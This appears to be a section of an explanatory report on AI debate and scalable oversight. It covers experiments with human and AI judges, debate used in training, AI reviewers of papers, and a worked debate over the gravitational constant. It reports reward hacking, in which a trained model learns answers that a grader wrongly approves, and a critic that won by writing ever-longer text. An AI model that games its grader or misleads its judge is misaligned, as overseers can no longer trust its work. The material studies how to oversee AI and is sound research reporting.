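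Carro and colleagues calculated the voting results by grouping individual judges' answers, and simple probability explains most of the benefit. The majority of three independent judges is right 65 percent of the time if each judge is right 60 percent of the time, but only 35 percent of the time if each is right 40 percent of the time. Voting therefore helps only after the debate has brought the typical judge above 50 percent. If a panel of physicists all trusted the same wrong value, voting would make the error look more certain.

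Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after reading a debate were right 75 percent of the time. These judgements made up only 28 percent of the total, so an overseer who relied on them alone would have to settle most claims in some other way.

### AI judges and false beliefs

The same debates helped AI judges much less. The table shows the results for models given no instructions about what to believe.

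| AI judge | Correct before | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

The change was statistically significant only for GPT-5.2, which improved, and Gemma, a small open model, which got worse. Most of the models probably knew the facts already and had little to gain. When the researchers instructed models to hold the false view, debate seldom changed the models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4 to 20 percent correct, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13 to 8 percent. These models may have been playing the role they were given, so this is weak evidence about how firmly a model holds its own beliefs.

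On panels of three AI judges, all copies of one model, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up in 26 percent of cases, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer corrected it in only 18 percent. On seven-judge panels drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent.

### A false belief and a wrong accepted value

The judges who began with a false view were in a similar position to an overseer who trusts a wrong value in a handbook. They had not tested the belief themselves, it fitted other things they believed, and they had to give it up because of an argument they could not fully check. Before anyone found Millikan's error, for example, a physicist who used his value for the electron's charge could cite a value for the Planck constant that seemed to confirm it.

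But in this experiment somebody already knew the answer. The facts about supersonic airliners are in print, and Claude Opus 4.5 had probably read them. The debater on the true side could cite them, while the other had to argue against them. In an open scientific question, the published record may be wrong, and both debaters have learned from it. Two AI systems debating BIPM's value of G in 2020 could not have cited the false torque from residual gas, because nobody had described it. The experiment shows that debate can pass on a correction one debater already knows, but it doesn't test whether debate can find a new one.

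Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their task was simple and that no outside experts had checked the statements. The difficulty came from unfamiliar subject matter rather than from long chains of reasoning, where obfuscated arguments would appear.

### Debate as a training signal

Developers can also use debate during training. They often have one AI model grade another's answers and reward those that score well. The trained model then tends to learn to give bad answers that the grader scores highly, which researchers call reward hacking.

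In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. When the model also had to play a critic who attacked each solution, the judge remained about as reliable as at the start. Peak accuracy was 72.6 percent without a critic, 74.7 percent with one, and 77.3 percent when the researchers replaced the judge with an answer key. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training with the answer key. It also kept accuracy near its peak, which is more useful because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

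The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless somebody prevents it. An overseer who receives a 40-page rebuttal of an accepted value should therefore not treat its length as evidence that it is right.

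Critics don't help every judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired stronger and weaker models on programming tasks and visual puzzles. Debate helped the weaker model judge answers in three of five pairings and had no clear effect in the other two. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. One written critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. An overseer with little time should therefore ask for one short critique and spend the rest checking it.

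### How good are AI reviewers?

A critic is only useful if its criticisms are right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from three AI models. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

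GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent on a measure that combined all three, while the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2 percent. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but more of their correct ones were important and well supported. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human reviewer had raised. The comparison somewhat favours the models because they were limited to five points per paper, while the human reviewers averaged almost nine. The human reviews were also public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

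Two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped in 21 percent of their points, compared with 3 percent for two human reviewers. An overseer who consults three AI reviewers therefore gets fewer than three independent opinions. Kim and colleagues also list 16 recurring weaknesses, including a poor grasp of methods specific to a subfield. Assessing a precision measurement often depends on knowing those methods. For instance, a reviewer has to know that a vacuum chamber still contains gas.

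*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise a bad experiment before anyone runs it. The researchers took experiments from published machine learning papers and planted one flaw in a copy of each design, typically by changing about 2 percent of the text. One common type of flaw changes a second factor along with the one under study, so nobody could tell which caused the result. The models saw both designs and had to choose the sounder one.

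The test had 1,858 pairs of designs, and a model got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly in both orders. Guessing would score 25 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9 percent, and Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6 percent on the pairs it agreed to answer. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43 percent, partly because its choice often depended on the order. These figures probably understate the models' ability, since the researchers removed the easiest pairs and estimate that 14 percent of the rest are not valid tests.

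More worryingly, the models sometimes chose a flawed design because it was more specific, openly disclosed its flaw, or followed common practice. A correct revision often departs from common practice, so a reviewer that prefers customary designs would tend to reject it. An overseer can test for this preference by showing the reviewer the same two designs in both orders, with every remark about what is customary removed.

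### A debate about G that ends in the laboratory

Debate could help in measurement because it can locate the step on which a disagreement depends. Suppose the overseer is not a physicist, and an AI system called Alice proposes that the gravitational constant G is 6.6739, close to NIST's new result, while Bob defends BIPM's 6.6755 (both in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²).

Bob points out that BIPM's two measurements of G agreed closely. Alice replies that they could share an error, and suggests the false torque from residual gas and uneven temperature. Bob accepts that the effect exists but doubts it is large enough. To explain the whole gap of 250 parts per million (ppm), the gas would have needed to supply about 7.8 piconewton metres, and NIST's estimate for its own chamber is only 1.4. Alice answers that the temperature differences at BIPM may have been larger.

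Alice and Bob now agree on the formulas and the arithmetic. They disagree only about how much torque the gas produced in BIPM's chamber, and more argument won't help because no paper contains that number. Irving and colleagues similarly point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals it.

The overseer should therefore end the debate and ask for an experiment. Alice and Bob would first have to agree on the largest temperature difference that BIPM's records allow. A laboratory with the apparatus would then set the gas pressure to the one BIPM used, warm one side of the chamber by several known amounts, and measure the false torque at each. If the torque at the agreed difference reaches about 7.8 piconewton metres, gas could explain the whole gap. If it stays below 2 piconewton metres, gas explains at most 64 ppm, and Alice's explanation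 fails. The laboratory would need to measure the false torque only to within about 1 piconewton metre, which is much easier than measuring G again.

If BIPM's records are too poor to set a limit on the temperature difference, the experiment can show only how large a difference would have been necessary. The past conditions then can't be recovered, and somebody has to measure G by another method.

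Even if Alice's gas explanation clearly fails, Alice's value of G could still be right, because BIPM could have made a different mistake. Under the usual rules, a debater who loses the disputed step loses the debate. Here, the overseer should instead record that the explanation failed and leave the value of G open.

The readings must come from the laboratory rather than the debaters. In the test with handwritten digits, the liar lost so often partly because the debaters could not fake the pixels. If Alice could write the temperature log, Bob would have no reliable evidence to cite.

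### Does approval show that a claim is correct?

Some claims cannot be settled by measuring a single number. Whether somebody copied a digit correctly has a clear answer, but deciding how much to allow for an unknown fault in an instrument takes judgement. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human approval does not show that the work is correct on tasks like the second, where human judgement is systematically flawed.

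Suppose that 1 percent of an AI system's revision claims are correct, and that reviewers approve 95 percent of the correct claims and 20 percent of the wrong ones. About 4.6 percent of the approved claims are then correct. If training for human approval has made the wrong claims so convincing that reviewers approve 90 percent of them, the figure falls to about 1.1 percent, barely above the 1 percent that were correct before review.

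Bowkis and colleagues add that even correct results can mislead when combined. Ten studies that share an assumption are not ten independent pieces of evidence, and if the same AI system wrote all ten, the shared assumption may be hard to see.

One reply is that science corrects itself, because later work tends to expose mistakes that were missed at first. Researchers who worry about undetected mistakes in AI safety research accept this for physics, where hypotheses are comparatively easy to test. But when the question is whether a powerful AI system is safe, they warn that the first sign of a mistake could be a disaster. An error in the gravitational constant G is far less dangerous, so physicists can approve a value provisionally and wait for later work to test it. The wait can be long, though. Millikan's error in the electron's charge took 15 years to expose, and the people who used his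 value in the meantime had no warning.

Another reply is that developers can train and test AI systems on easier problems with known answers, such as the simulated worlds with altered laws, and trust that the skill carries over to harder ones. But nobody can directly confirm that it does without being able to judge the harder problems.

A third reply is to split the work into parts that people can judge, as debate does. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because existing methods have no good way to recombine the parts when their uncertainties are related. This objection is serious for a recommended constant, which combines many measurements with shared inputs, but weaker when the whole dispute is about one torque.

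Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, suggest ignoring how convincing an argument sounds and counting a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI system says. Suppose an AI system has compiled a table of several thousand values and a tenth of them are wrong. An overseer who compares n randomly chosen entries with the original papers will miss every error with probability 0.9ⁿ. That falls below 1 percent after 44 checks, even if the overseer understands nothing else about the table.

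People also make mistakes when checking. If the overseer wrongly rejects 1 percent of correct entries, and one rejection is enough to reject the table, a table with no errors will pass 44 checks only 64 percent of the time. Having a second person recheck each rejected entry would solve most of this problem.

Nobody can state the chance that a check would expose an unknown systematic error. OPERA's neutrino result passed all its early checks, but none of them could have revealed the delay in the clock signal.
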